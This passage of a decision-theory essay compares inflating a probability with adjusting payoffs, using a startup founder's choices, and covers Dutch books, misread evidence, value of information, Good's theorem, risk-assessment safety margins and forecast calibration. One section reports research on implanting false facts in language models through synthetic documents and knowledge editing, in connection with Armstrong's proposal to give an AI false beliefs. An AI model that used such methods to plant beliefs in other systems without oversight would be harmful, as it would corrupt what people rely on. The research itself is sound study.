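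| Low demand, success | 2% | 18% |
| Low demand, failure | 78% | 8.7% |

Her probability of high demand is now 73%, although she never meant to change it. Demand is high in 80% of the cases where she succeeds and in only 13% of the cases where she fails, so raising her probability of success also raises her probability of high demand. The lease now seems to be worth 0.73 − 0.27, or about 0.47, so she signs it and loses 0.6 on average.

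The change also affects her other beliefs that depend on demand. Suppose a large rival has a 70% chance of entering the market if demand is high and a 10% chance if it is low, however well her own bicycle does. Her probability that the rival enters rises from 22% to 54%. She adopted the 90% because it was comforting, but it also makes her worry about a competitor she used to think unlikely.

The new beliefs are consistent with each other. They would be correct if she had received evidence for success with a likelihood ratio of 81, but she has received none. An ideal agent that shifted its beliefs in the same way would also arrive at 73%, so the spread isn't limited to bounded reasoners, although *Why can't we use wrong probabilities in real life?* might suggest that it is. The ideal agent could, however, adjust every payoff to match.

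### Changing only one number

The founder might prefer to change her probability of success from 10% to 90% and leave her other beliefs as they were. She would still put the chance of high demand at 20%, and the chance of success at 40% if demand is high and 2.5% if it is low. But those figures imply a 10% chance of success, which contradicts her new 90%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* gives a simpler example of the same fault. Someone who is more confident that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number has made a mistake, because six is an even number.

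A clever bettor could take money from her without any risk. She thinks 0.90 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if her bicycle succeeds, so she buys one. She also sells two tickets at prices she considers fair:

- one that pays 1 if demand is high and the bicycle succeeds, for 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08
- one that pays 1 if demand is low and the bicycle succeeds, for 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.02

She has paid 0.90 for her ticket and received 0.10 for the two she sold. If the bicycle succeeds, she collects 1 on her ticket and pays 1 on one of the two she sold. If it fails, no ticket pays out. She loses 0.80 either way. De Finetti's result implies that no single set of probabilities makes all three tickets fair at these prices.

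She can avoid this by refusing to bet, but the contradiction still affects her ordinary decisions. If she uses her 90% probability of success directly, she prefers the second buyer's offer of 5 billion dollars, payable only on success, to a sure 1.2 billion. If she calculates the probability of success from her beliefs about demand, she gets 10% and refuses the offer. Similarly, she refuses the lease if she uses her 20% probability of high demand, but signs it if she reasons backwards from her 90% for success, which gives a 73% probability of high demand.

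An overwritten belief may also change back. Each time she estimates her chances from her beliefs about demand, she gets 10% again. To keep the 90%, she has to avoid that calculation or remember to ignore its result.

### Keeping demand at 20%

The founder can avoid the contradiction without changing her view of demand, but she has to change her view of how much success depends on it. High demand has a 20% chance, so it can contribute at most 20 percentage points to the 90% chance of success she wants. The other 70 have to come from low demand, which has an 80% chance. So even if success were certain when demand is high, it would need a probability of 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%, when demand is low.

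She used to think high demand made success 16 times as likely, but now she thinks it makes success at most 1.14 times as likely. She still refuses the lease, because that decision depends only on the 20%. She makes mistakes when a decision depends on the connection between demand and success.

Suppose the first buyer offers a different contract. He will pay $1.2 billion for the idea if demand turns out to be low, but if it turns out to be high, she keeps the idea and builds the company. At the accurate probabilities, this contract is worth 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.08 × 9 = 1.68 billion dollars, compared with $1.2 billion from the plain sale. But with her new beliefs, and the prize cut from $9 billion to $1 billion to match, the contract seems to be worth at most 0.96 + 0.2 = 1.16 billion dollars. She now thinks her bicycle would do about as well in a weak market as in a strong one, so she sees little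 benefit in keeping the idea only when demand is high. She chooses the plain sale and gives up $480 million on average.

### How much compensation the lease needs

The founder can correct the lease decision by adjusting her payoffs to compensate fully for the wrong probability. If she shifts all her beliefs together, she has to divide every payoff by nine in scenarios where she succeeds and multiply every payoff by nine in scenarios where she fails.

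| World | Probability she uses | Lease payoff | Compensated payoff | Probability × compensated payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High demand, success | 72% | 1 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| High demand, failure | 1.3% | 1 | 9 | 0.12 |
| Low demand, success | 18% | −1 | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| Low demand, failure | 8.7% | −1 | −9 | −0.78 |

The last column adds up to −0.6, the same as with accurate probabilities, so she turns the lease down. But she had to split each payment into a success part and a failure part, even though the lease pays the same whether or not her bicycle succeeds. She must do this for every decision that depends on anything connected with success, including how many staff to hire and whether to buy shares in a bicycle maker.

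As a shortcut, she can multiply the lease's payoff by 0.27 (0.2/0.73) if demand is high and by 3 (0.8/0.27) if demand is low, without considering success. As before, though, she needs the accurate probability to find these rates, and with it she could value the lease directly.

Some decisions need no adjustment. If rain is independent of her success, she can decide about an umbrella with ordinary payoffs, because the two conversion rates average to 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 9 = 1. But to identify these decisions, she has to know what is connected with her success. A bounded reasoner often hasn't worked this out before she needs it. She may not have noticed, for example, that the landlord's offer had anything to do with her startup.

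It is even harder for her to compensate if she keeps the probability of high demand at 20%. Suppose she makes success 90% likely whatever the demand. The prize of 9 for building then has to count as 4 when demand is high and as 0.25 when it is low, and the two failure worlds need different rates as well. She now needs four conversion rates, whereas she needed only two when she shifted all her beliefs together. If she instead makes success certain under high demand, no rates will work, because she has given zero probability to the world with high demand and failure, whose accurate probability is 12%.

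### Armstrong's exchange with a commenter

Armstrong worried that false beliefs might not be stable. In the discussion under *Utility vs Probability*, a commenter challenged him to give a single case in which changing an agent's beliefs and changing its utilities would lead to different outcomes.

A probability is tied to many others, including conditional probabilities and the probabilities of "A and B" and "A or B", so anyone who changes one has to keep the rest consistent. Armstrong gave this as a reason to change an AI's utilities instead, which he wrote "had consistency built in". At first he had pointed to the case where a probability falls towards zero, because "I am in an impossible world" seemed to him a more dangerous thought than "I am in a world I cannot improve or worsen". He admitted then that his real reason was less precise. The suggestions he had heard for giving an AI false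 beliefs all seemed to fail, so changing the utilities felt safer.

The commenter replied that the normal way to make X more likely is to raise the probability of every world where X is true, for example by doubling it. This is equivalent to observing evidence for X, and to Armstrong's own method of changing the utilities. Armstrong had already suspected that changing an agent's initial probabilities might be equivalent to his method.

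For an ideal agent, the commenter is right. Such an agent has a probability for every world, so once it has doubled the right ones, all the conditional and joint probabilities follow. As long as it can't affect X and gives every world some probability, it will make the same choices whichever method the designer uses. Even paying it for forecasts wouldn't reveal the difference. If the founder is paid under a rule that normally rewards honest forecasts most, and she believes 10% but counts everything double when her product succeeds, including this payment, she does best by forecasting 18%. A founder who had doubled her odds of success would give the same figure. Armstrong's impossible world is an exception, but only when the probability is exactly zero. An agent in a world it had ruled out has no rule for what to believe next, whereas an agent with nothing to gain or lose there can still tell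 which world it is in.

For a bounded agent, Armstrong's second answer is right. The founder has a few linked estimates, not a list of possible worlds whose probabilities she can double. She can change those estimates in several arithmetically consistent ways, each of which leads to different decisions about the lease or the buyer's contract. If she changes her utilities instead, she doesn't have to revise any beliefs.

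To act in every respect as if she believed her chance of success was 90%, a founder who believes it is 10% would have to count all payoffs 81 times as much in the worlds where she succeeds. This includes the payoffs from the lease, which she would then sign. She might easily apply the factor to building the company and forget about the lease. No single probability of success would then explain her behaviour, but this mistake does less harm than changing her belief about success without changing all the related beliefs. She refuses a lease that really is bad, and if the landlord asks how likely high demand is, she can still tell him 20%.

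Recent experiments on language models are relevant to Armstrong's worry about stability. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter model. They got the best results by training it on tens of thousands of machine-written documents that treated the fact as true. A model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F tended to use the higher temperature in related tasks, such as programming a smart oven. Plausible falsehoods usually survived argument, but blatant ones were fragile. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, then identified the law as false when asked to criticize a text about it. Editing a stored fact directly, which resembles overwriting one number, often failed to change related beliefs. *SUIT* (2025) reports a test of 100 such edits in which AlphaEdit scored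 only 21% on facts that followed logically from the edit.

When training changes the probability a model assigns to one claim, the probabilities of related claims may move a lot or hardly at all. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used models' internal activity to estimate the probabilities they assigned to various statements. After training on false baking advice, the probability of the target claim rose by 53 percentage points in a model with 3 billion parameters, and that of related claims rose by 27. In a model with 8 billion, the target rose by 38 points and related claims fell by 2. Each set of related claims had only 20 statements. Training on falsehoods also narrowed the larger model's gap in probability between plainly true and plainly false statements from 88 points to about 73, but training on ordinary mathematics problems narrowed it almost as much, to 75. Sutradhar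 and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, also found that training a model on a single false fact made it worse at telling real things from invented ones. A model they trained to accept whatever fact appeared in its instructions kept most of that ability but gave up the false facts more readily when challenged.

### Safety margins that multiply

Many people would round an uncertain figure upwards to be safe, though few would turn 10% into 90%. If someone rounds up several figures and multiplies them together, the result can be much more cautious than they intended.

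Suppose the founder needs to set aside cash for the launch. She multiplies the number of months it will take by the number of staff and the monthly cost per person. All three are uncertain, and she treats each as lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. This is a common choice for quantities that can't be negative and may turn out several times larger than expected. To be safe, she sets each factor at its 95th percentile, the value it has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

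If the three factors are independent and equally uncertain, multiplying their 95th percentiles gives a figure at about the 99.8th percentile of the total cost. The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so the founder's figure is 3 × 1.645 single-factor standard deviations above the middle. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √3 times that of one factor. Her figure is therefore √3 × 1.645, or 2.85, standard deviations above the middle. The launch has about a 0.2% chance of costing more than her figure, although she thought she was accepting a 5% chance.

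If each factor's 95th percentile is twice its median, this caution leads her to set aside eight times the median cost. A reserve of 3.3 times the median would have given her the 5% risk she wanted, so she ties up 2.4 times as much money as she needs. Setting each factor at about its 83rd percentile would have produced the right reserve, but that figure depends on how many factors there are and how they are related. If all three always rose and fell together, setting each at its 95th percentile would be correct. The only reliable method is to estimate each factor accurately and add the safety margin once, at the end.

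Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) that American health regulators were making this mistake on a large scale. To estimate the cancer risk from a chemical, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worked out how much of it escaped into the environment, how much reached people, and how dangerous each dose was. At each step, its staff tended to choose the assumption that gave the higher risk. They often assumed that factories ran at full capacity and, for some estimates, that a person spent a whole lifetime outdoors at the most polluted spot. Converting doses from mice to humans by surface area rather than weight raised the estimated risk about thirteenfold.

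Safety margins multiply, even though each one may look prudent on its own. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and assessors set each at twice its expected value, their estimate will be 32 times the expected risk. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts considered two possible values for each of three factors, and their highest risk estimate was 35,000 times their lowest.

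In practice, assessors exaggerate risks most when they know least about them, so the risks can end up in the wrong order. Exaggerating every risk by the same factor would preserve the order. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two substances, A and B, where A is actually twice as dangerous as B. If assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten, B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A. A regulator who believes the figures will control B more strictly, and if people then switch from B to A, more of them will get cancer.

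A similar problem arose when the EPA decided in 1985 to reduce lead in petrol. Critics said that this would increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. The agency estimated the benzene risk by extrapolating from workers exposed to more than a thousand times the normal level, and applied the result to the whole population. Its lead estimate was far less cautious. When it counted deaths from heart disease, for example, it included only white men aged 40 to 59, because the best data covered that group. The comparison was therefore biased against reducing lead, but this didn't change the outcome, because the EPA thought that less lead might prevent 5,000 deaths a year, while even the inflated estimate for benzene from petrol stations was under four cancers a year.

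In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration disputed the claim in Congress that risk experts are overcautious. The lead estimate gives the director's position some support, since it left out most of the population. A high estimate can also be correct without any added caution. Nichols and Zeckhauser want regulators to use the expected risk, which can be well above the most likely one. If experts give a 90% chance to a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance to a risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is about 2 in 100,000, nearly twice the most likely figure but only a fifth of the cautious one.

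The more uncertain a quantity is, the further its expected value can lie above its median. If the 95th percentile of a lognormal factor is about 220 times its median, the expected value about equals the 95th percentile. Models' estimates of the effects of very small doses often differed by factors of hundreds or thousands, so a high figure might be reasonable for those effects. The same argument can't justify generous margins for the weather or factory output, which are much less uncertain.

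Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that if cancer is a worse way to die, regulators should give more weight to each cancer death they prevent, rather than raise the estimated risk as some people want. They compare this with choosing between two reading programmes, one of which works better for weak students. A school that cares most about weak students should place a higher value on their progress, not overstate how much progress the programme will bring. Inflated estimates also lose their effect once policymakers learn that they are inflated. Some will then discount the figures by a guess of their own, and they may discount an accurate warning just as heavily.

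## How evidence is misread after the change

Even if the founder's 90% left her other beliefs unchanged, it would cause trouble when she got new evidence. Suppose she surveys customers. The survey has an 80% chance of a good result if the product would succeed and a 40% chance if it would fail, so a good result has a likelihood ratio of 2. It raises the accurate odds of success from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 18.2%. Building is now worth 1.64, more than the 1.2 she would get by selling, so she should build.

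A founder who has replaced a 10% chance of 9 with a 90% chance of 1 sees the same result and sells. The result doubles her odds from 9:1 to 18:1, a probability of 94.7%, so with a prize of 1 she values building at only 0.95. By selling, she gives up about $440 million on average. *Why can’t we use wrong probabilities in real life?* uses this 2:1 update as its example of how a wrong probability spoils the use of evidence. The table extends the example to other results.

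| Likelihood ratio | Accurate probability | True value of building | Inflated probability | Value she calculates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 1.2% | 0.11 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 5.3% | 0.47 | 81.8% | 0.82 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 10% | 0.90 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 18.2% | 1.64 | 94.7% | 0.95 |
| 10 | 52.6% | 4.74 | 98.9% | 0.99 |
| Proof of success | 100% | 9 | 100% | 1 |

She values building correctly only when there is no evidence, and she misjudges it after bad news as well as good. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/9, for example, building is worth only 0.11, so she should accept an offer of 0.3 for the idea. She refuses because she values building at 0.50.

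Very weak evidence moves a 10% probability and a 90% probability by about the same number of percentage points. (A small change in the log odds changes a probability p in proportion to p × (1 − p), which is 0.09 in both cases.) But each point adds 0.09 to the value of building when the prize is 9 and only 0.01 when it is 1, so she reacts about a ninth as much as she should. The shortfall is larger with strong good news, because her probability can rise by only ten points. The survey adds 0.74 to the true value of building and 0.05 to hers.

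With a prize of 1, she would need a 164% probability of success to reach the correct value of 1.64. The comment says that something has gone wrong when an estimate comes out at 164%, and suggests an upper limit of 900%. That limit is the last row of the table. If success were certain, building would be worth 9, and a prize of 1 would need a "probability" of 900% to match it. A number that can go up to 900% is nine times the probability of success, and it doesn't follow the usual rules for updating. The founder would have to divide it by nine, update the result and multiply by nine again, so she would be updating the accurate 10%.

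### The sale should have lost value

If the founder rescales every payoff, she reads the survey correctly. Full compensation counts each dollar at a ninth of its value if the product succeeds and at nine times its value if it fails. At a 94.7% chance of success, building is worth 0.95 to her, the same figure that led the other founder to sell. But the sale is now worth 0.947 × 0.133 + 0.053 × 10.8, or 0.69, so she builds. The good news makes a fixed sum less attractive to her because it makes success more likely, and she values each dollar least if the product succeeds.

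The other founder's figure of 0.95 is therefore correct in the rescaled units, but she mistakenly compares it with 1.2, a figure in ordinary dollars. Before the survey, the sale happened to be worth 1.2 in both units, so mixing them did no harm. The survey changed the sale's value in the rescaled units, but she had no reason to notice because the buyer's offer was still $1.2 billion.

The general proof takes one more line of algebra than the one for choices without evidence. Write L(s) for the probability of the evidence in state s. Updating multiplies each state's probability by L(s), then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The products in the two calculations become

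L(s) × p(s) × U(a, s) / (sum of L × p over all states)

L(s) × q(s) × V(a, s) / (sum of L × q over all states)

Since q × V equals p × U, only the totals differ. With the likelihoods scaled to 2 for success and 1 for failure, the total is 1.1 for the accurate probabilities and 1.9 for the inflated ones. Each total is the same for every option, so it doesn't change how the options rank. Full compensation shrinks the values of both building and selling to 58% of their true size, and the founder still chooses correctly.

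### When the evidence itself matters to the agent

A founder who puts the chance of success at 10% and one who puts it at 90% but rescales every payoff would both pay 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 on success. The good result doubles the odds implied by that price, so both would then pay 18 cents.

In *Bayesianism without priors, acts without consequences*, Nau (2005) gives the general condition under which this works. He studies the rates at which an agent will bet money, which are risk-neutral probabilities like those used to price options. Bayes' rule, which multiplies odds by the likelihood ratio, updates these rates correctly if, once it is settled whether the hypothesis is true, the agent has no stake in the experiment and no influence over it. Nobody then needs to know the agent's true initial probabilities. The survey meets this condition because, once it is settled whether the product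 would succeed, the founder doesn't care what the survey shows and can't affect it.

Suppose she replaces the survey with a trial launch that she pays for with her own savings. The launch is just as reliable as the survey, but a bad result would use up her savings. An extra dollar would then be worth three times as much to her, whether or not the product would eventually succeed.

| Product | Trial | Accurate probability | Value of a dollar | Probability × value |
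|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would succeed | Good | 8% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Would succeed | Bad | 2% | 3 | 0.06 |
| Would fail | Good | 36% | 1 | 0.36 |
| Would fail | Bad | 54% | 3 | 1.62 |

Before the trial, her betting rate for success is 0.14 out of a total of 2.12, or 6.6%. This is below the accurate probability of 10% because a ticket on success tends to pay out when the trial has gone well and she needs the money less. When the trial comes out well, the accurate probability rises to 18.2% and she should build. An adviser who knew only her betting rate and the published reliability of such trials would double the odds, get 12.4%, value building at 1.12 and tell her to sell.

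The adviser would get the right answer by also using her betting rates for the trial's result. By those rates, a good result has a 57% chance if the product would succeed and an 18% chance if it would fail. The likelihood ratio is 3.1, which raises 6.6% to 18.2%. But nobody could learn this ratio by studying other companies' trials, because it depends on the state of her savings.

A more familiar problem arises when the founder can influence the experiment. If she talks her friends into placing orders, the chance of a good trial might rise to 90% for a product that would succeed and 80% for one that would fail. A good result would then raise the probability of success only to 11.1%, and she should sell. If she still treats it as 2:1 evidence, she builds and loses 0.2. A founder with an accurate initial probability could make the same mistake, so it isn't specific to wrong probabilities. In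 Karni's theory in which a person's actions can affect what happens, the updated probabilities depend on both the action and the evidence, as they need to here.

### What a test is worth before anyone runs it

The founder first has to decide whether to commission the survey. At the accurate probabilities, it has a 44% chance of coming out well, in which case she builds, with an expected utility of 1.636. If it comes out badly, which has a 56% chance, the probability of success falls to 3.6% and building is worth only 0.32, so she sells for 1.2. Her expected utility with the survey is 0.44 × 1.636 + 0.56 × 1.2 = 1.392. Without it she would sell for 1.2, so the value of information is 0.192, and she should pay up to $192 million for the survey.

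The founder with the 90% chance of 1 would pay nothing for the survey. She would value building at 0.95 after a good result and 0.75 after a bad one, and would sell in both cases. According to the teaching slide *Value-of-Information*, information has no value if it will not change your decision. She would also refuse to pay for a perfect test, whose true value is 0.78, because even certain success is worth only 1 to her. If she had raised the probability to 90% and left the prize at 9, the survey would still seem worthless, but this time because she would build whatever it showed.

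Full compensation also gives the right value here. When each result is weighted by its inflated chance, building after a good result contributes 0.72 and selling after a bad one contributes 0.672. The total is 1.392, as before, so she would pay up to 0.192.

A founder with partial compensation can undervalue a test even when she would respond to it correctly. Suppose the buyer offers only 0.85. She correctly builds if she has no survey, and with one she would correctly build after a good result and sell after a bad one. The survey is worth 0.296 at the accurate probabilities, but she calculates its value as 0.024 and won't pay more than $24 million for it.

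When the choice is between building and a fixed price, though, she adjusts the value she puts on building in the right direction after good or bad news, but by less than she should. Any news that changes her mind would therefore also change the mind of a founder using the accurate probability. She loses money by ignoring useful evidence and by not looking for it.

### Good's theorem and its exceptions

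In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers expected utility. It raises expected utility if there is any chance that it will affect the decision. The founder can always ignore the survey and do what she would have done without it, so whatever the result, her best choice is at least as good as that. Averaged over all the results, deciding after the survey is at least as good as deciding before it.

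The argument makes several assumptions, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion "clearly false" without them. One assumption is that looking changes only what the agent knows. Suppose news of the survey made the buyer cut his offer from 1.2 to 0.5. The founder's expected utility would then fall from 1.2 to 1.0, even if the survey were free.

The agent must also be certain that she will update correctly. Neth drops this assumption in *Rational Aversion to Information* and shows that rationality can then require an agent to refuse free, relevant information. Suppose a weak survey gives a good result for 50% of products that would succeed and 45% of those that would fail. A good result raises the probability of success only to 11%, so the founder should still sell. If she knows that she would overreact to any good result and build, the free survey costs her $96 million on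 average.

Nau's *Research Summary* draws a related distinction between the probability someone assigns today, supposing certain news arrives, and the probability she holds once it has arrived. Consistency constrains the first, but the second may differ because her beliefs can change in the meantime. The founder might plan today to treat a good survey as weak evidence and find tomorrow that she can't.

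Good's result doesn't require the evidence to be certain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends it to people who learn something without being sure of it and update by Jeffrey's rule. For example, the founder might hear the survey result over a bad telephone line and be 80% sure that it was good. Her probability of success is then 0.8 × 18.2% + 0.2 × 3.6%, or about 15.3%. Building is worth 1.37, so the call is enough to stop her selling.

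Imprecise beliefs are a more serious exception. Some people can't give an exact probability and would say only that a claim has, for instance, between a 10% and a 90% chance of being true. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to such beliefs under the existing decision theories that seem plausible for them. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern argue that people who hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one are sometimes better off ignoring relevant information, partly because of dilation, in which learning something widens the range of probabilities they consider possible.

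A fair coin shows how dilation works. Suppose the founder puts her chance of success anywhere from 10% to 90%, and gives exactly 50% to heads on a coin toss unrelated to her product. A friend who has learned both outcomes then tells her either that heads and success go together (both happen or neither does) or that heads and failure do. The chance of heads now equals the chance of success in the first case and the chance of failure in the second, so either way it ranges from 10% to 90%. If she judges bets by their worst case, she would pay $1 for a ticket worth $3 on heads before hearing her friend. She would refuse the same ticket afterwards whatever the friend said, so she has a reason beforehand to avoid the conversation.

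Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, question Good's theorem in a different way. They replace "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and say that looking first is rational only when it is a way to do this. A founder with a 90% chance of 1 can't follow this advice by commissioning the survey, because she would sell whatever the answer was. No exception to the theorem is involved, since her probabilities are exact, she updates by Bayes' rule, and the survey affects neither the product nor the buyer's offer. The theorem holds by her own calculation, which gives the survey a value of zero, not a negative value. But it doesn't prevent her from calculating that value with the wrong prize.

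### Learning from many ventures

The survey gives the founder evidence about one startup. If she invests in a long series of similar ventures, she can also learn how often they succeed. Statisticians often represent starting beliefs about a success rate with a Beta prior. Beta(a, b) is a probability distribution over possible success rates that works as if she had already seen a successes and b failures. Her estimated chance of success is then a/(a + b), and each new success adds one to a, while each new failure adds one to b.

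An investor who starts from Beta(1, 9) expects 10% of ventures to succeed. If 9 out of 90 do, she ends at Beta(10, 90) and still expects 10%. With a prize of 9, each venture is worth 0.9 to her throughout. The founder with the comfortable belief starts from Beta(9, 1), which gives 90%, and a prize of 1. She learns from the same results:

| Ventures seen | Successes | Her probability of success | Her value for the next venture |
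|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 30 | 3 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 90 | 9 | 18% | 0.18 |
| 990 | 99 | 10.8% | 0.11 |

After 90 ventures she has nearly learned the correct success rate, but she values the next venture at a fifth of its true worth. Her decisions get worse as she learns more, because experience corrects her probability but not her prize, which should be 5 at a success rate of 18%. If a buyer offers 0.5 for the venture, she accepts and loses 0.4. She reacted too little to the single survey, but now she lowers her valuation by 80% on results that should have left it unchanged.

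Even full compensation for a single startup fails if she keeps using it for the whole series. Its conversion rates, 1/9 on success and 9 on failure, are meant for a belief of 90% that replaced one of 10%. If she still uses them when her belief is 18%, a venture is worth $180 million to her after conversion, while each dollar of a sure payment counts as 0.18 × 1/9 + 0.82 × 9, or 7.4 dollars. She would therefore sell a venture worth $900 million for anything over $24 million.

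Her prior is wrong about the long-run success rate, so to compensate fully she would have to treat each possible rate as part of the state and adjust her payoffs separately for each one. At a success rate r, she would multiply them by the ratio between the two priors, which is ((1 − r)/r)<sup>8</sup>. If half of all ventures succeed, the payoffs stay the same. If a tenth succeed, she would have to multiply every payoff by 9<sup>8</sup>, or about 43 million, and if nine tenths succeed, she would have to divide by the same number. These adjustments guarantee the right decision after any run of results, but few people would find them simpler than believing 10%.

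### Deliberate bias and honest error look the same

A founder who assumed a 90% success rate and then sees nine out of ten ventures fail has to decide what to correct. If the 90% was a mistake and the prize really is 1, she should lower only the probability. If she inflated the probability on purpose and shrank the prize to match, she should raise the prize as she lowers the probability. The results are the same in both cases, so she can't use them to choose between the two corrections.

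Her beliefs don't reveal the difference either. According to *Rationality of Belief*, economic theory and decision theory define rational belief by internal consistency alone. A founder who starts at 90% and updates by Bayes' rule meets that standard as well as one who starts at 10%.

The misreading gets worse when the original estimate was also wrong. Suppose that 18 of the 90 ventures succeed, twice as many as the earlier evidence suggested. An investor who started from Beta(1, 9) raises her estimate from 10% to 19%, values a venture at 1.71 and no longer sells at 1.2. The founder who started from Beta(9, 1) lowers her estimate from 90% to 27%, values a venture at 0.27 and sells more readily than before. She treats better results than expected as bad news because her deliberate exaggeration was much larger than the error in the original estimate that she needed to detect.

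### Recording the offset

She could reply that she only needs to record how much she exaggerated and undo it when it matters. This works if she records the factor by which she multiplied the odds of success, which was 81. After the good survey, she divides her odds of 18:1 by 81 and gets 2:9, or 18.2%. After a bad survey, she divides 3:1 by 81 and gets 1:27, or 3.6%. She can remove the exaggeration before or after the update and get the same result, because both steps only multiply the odds.

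Subtracting percentage points doesn't work. She added 80 points to get from 10% to 90%, but subtracting 80 from the 75% she believes after a bad survey gives −5%. Dividing the odds by 81 would also be wrong for the series of ventures, where it would turn her 18% into less than 0.3%. There she has to record that her prior contains eight successes too many and eight failures too few. Correcting both counts turns Beta(18, 82) into Beta(10, 90) and returns the estimate to 10%. A founder who had made herself certain of success could not recover her original estimate, because no finite correction lowers a probability of 100%.

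With the right record, she can use every piece of evidence correctly. But she can also calculate the accurate probability of 10% from the record and the 90%, just as she could recover her true payoffs from the conversion rates. She stores two numbers instead of one, and must remember which figures she has already corrected. If she mistakes the 10% for an inflated figure and divides its odds by 81 again, she gets about 0.14%.

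The founder could give the record to a business partner and keep only the comfortable belief of 90%. The partner would have to use 10% when interpreting the surveys, judging what the tests are worth and deciding whether to sell the company. The founder could go on believing 90% as long as she left those decisions to the partner and, if the partner sold, never asked why.

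## Whether accurate probabilities are easier to learn and use

The partner can use 10% only if somebody has worked it out. The startup comment under *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* gives a reason to aim for that figure from the start. Spelled out, the argument is that many pairs of probability and utility lead to the right choices, but the accurate probability is the easiest target because a learner can get it directly from frequencies. The commenter also knows of no method that finds a right pair better than learning the probability and the utility separately.

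Full compensation already provides the many pairs, but the claims about learning are harder to judge. Research on forecasting mostly supports the claim about frequencies, while research on training models for particular decisions has found exceptions to the claim about separate learning.

### Learning from frequencies

Suppose the founder studies 90 past ventures, of which nine succeeded and paid 9 each. She learns the success rate by counting and the payoff from the winners' accounts. If she had started by assuming a 90% chance of earning 1, this evidence would contradict both numbers.

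She could also ignore both numbers and average the profits, which gives 0.9 per venture, enough to compare building with a fixed offer. But if the government announces a bonus of 1 for every success, the value of a venture rises to 1.0 if ventures have a 10% chance of paying 9, and to 1.8 if they have a 90% chance of paying 1. A founder who had learned only the average couldn't tell these cases apart and would have to wait for new results.

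Probabilities are harder to check than prizes, because nobody ever observes one. A forecaster sees rain or no rain, never "30%". Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain how outcomes can stand in for the missing probabilities. Count rain as 1 and dry weather as 0, and score each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome. The average score then splits into two parts:

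average squared error = average of (forecast − accurate probability)² + average of (outcome − accurate probability)²

The second part is the same for everyone who forecasts the same events from the same information. Comparing two forecasters' scores therefore shows who is closer to the accurate probabilities, even if nobody knows what those are. On ventures that succeed one time in ten, a forecast of 10% scores 0.09 on average and a forecast of 90% scores 0.73. The difference, 0.64, is the square of 0.8, the distance between 90% and the accurate 10%. But the comparison needs many ventures, because after a single success the 90% forecast has the better score, 0.01 against 0.81.

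### One forecast for every threshold

If forecasts are calibrated, everybody can take them at face value, whatever they have at stake. The proof is short when there are two outcomes and two options. Suppose carrying an umbrella gains G if it rains and loses C if it stays dry. Collect all the days on which the forecast was v. Since the forecasts are calibrated, it rains on a share v of those days, so carrying the umbrella is worth, per day,

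v × G − (1 − v) × C

This is positive exactly when v is above C/(G + C), the threshold. A rule that uses only the forecast must treat all these days alike. (Tossing a coin each morning would only give a mixture of the two results.) Its best choice is to carry the umbrella if v is above the threshold and leave it at home if v is below. This holds for every value of v, so no rule based only on the forecasts does better over the year than this one. G and C can be any positive numbers, so the proof works for the woman with the baby and for people who hardly mind getting wet.

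Gopalan and Hu prove the same for any number of options. They also prove the reverse, that forecasts must be calibrated if taking them at face value is best in every possible decision. In the umbrella case, for example, suppose it rains on only 40% of the days with a forecast of 67%. Anyone with a threshold between 40% and 67% will take an umbrella on those days, and would do better not to.

A forecaster could have tripled the odds, turning a 40% chance of rain into 67%, to help people who carry an umbrella only when rain is more likely than not. The table shows how this affects people who use the correct thresholds for themselves.

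| Decision | Gain if it rains | Loss if it stays dry | Threshold | Choice at 40% | Choice at 67% | Average loss from the inflated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella | 6 | 2 | 25% | Carry it | Carry it | 0 |
| Move a party indoors | 4 | 4 | 50% | Stay outside | Move | 0.8 |
| Turn off the sprinklers | 2 | 3 | 60% | Leave them on | Turn them off | 1.0 |

The inflated forecast makes no difference to the umbrella but misleads the host and the gardener. With the accurate 40%, all three choose correctly.

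In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) call this guarantee "no regrets" and pair it with "no surprises", which means that people do, on average, exactly as well as the forecasts led them to expect. The host loses both guarantees. At 67%, he expects to gain 1.33 by moving the party, but on average he loses 0.8.

A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) point out that a forecaster who always announces the average is calibrated. Suppose it rains on 20 days out of 100. If the forecaster announces 20% every day, someone with a threshold of 25% never takes her umbrella. Another forecaster announces 60% on 25 days, 15 of which are wet, and about 7% on the other 75, 5 of which are wet. He is also calibrated, but his forecasts are worth 70 units to her over the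 100 days. A learner therefore needs to find out which days to treat differently, as well as how often it rains.

### When perfect calibration is too much to ask

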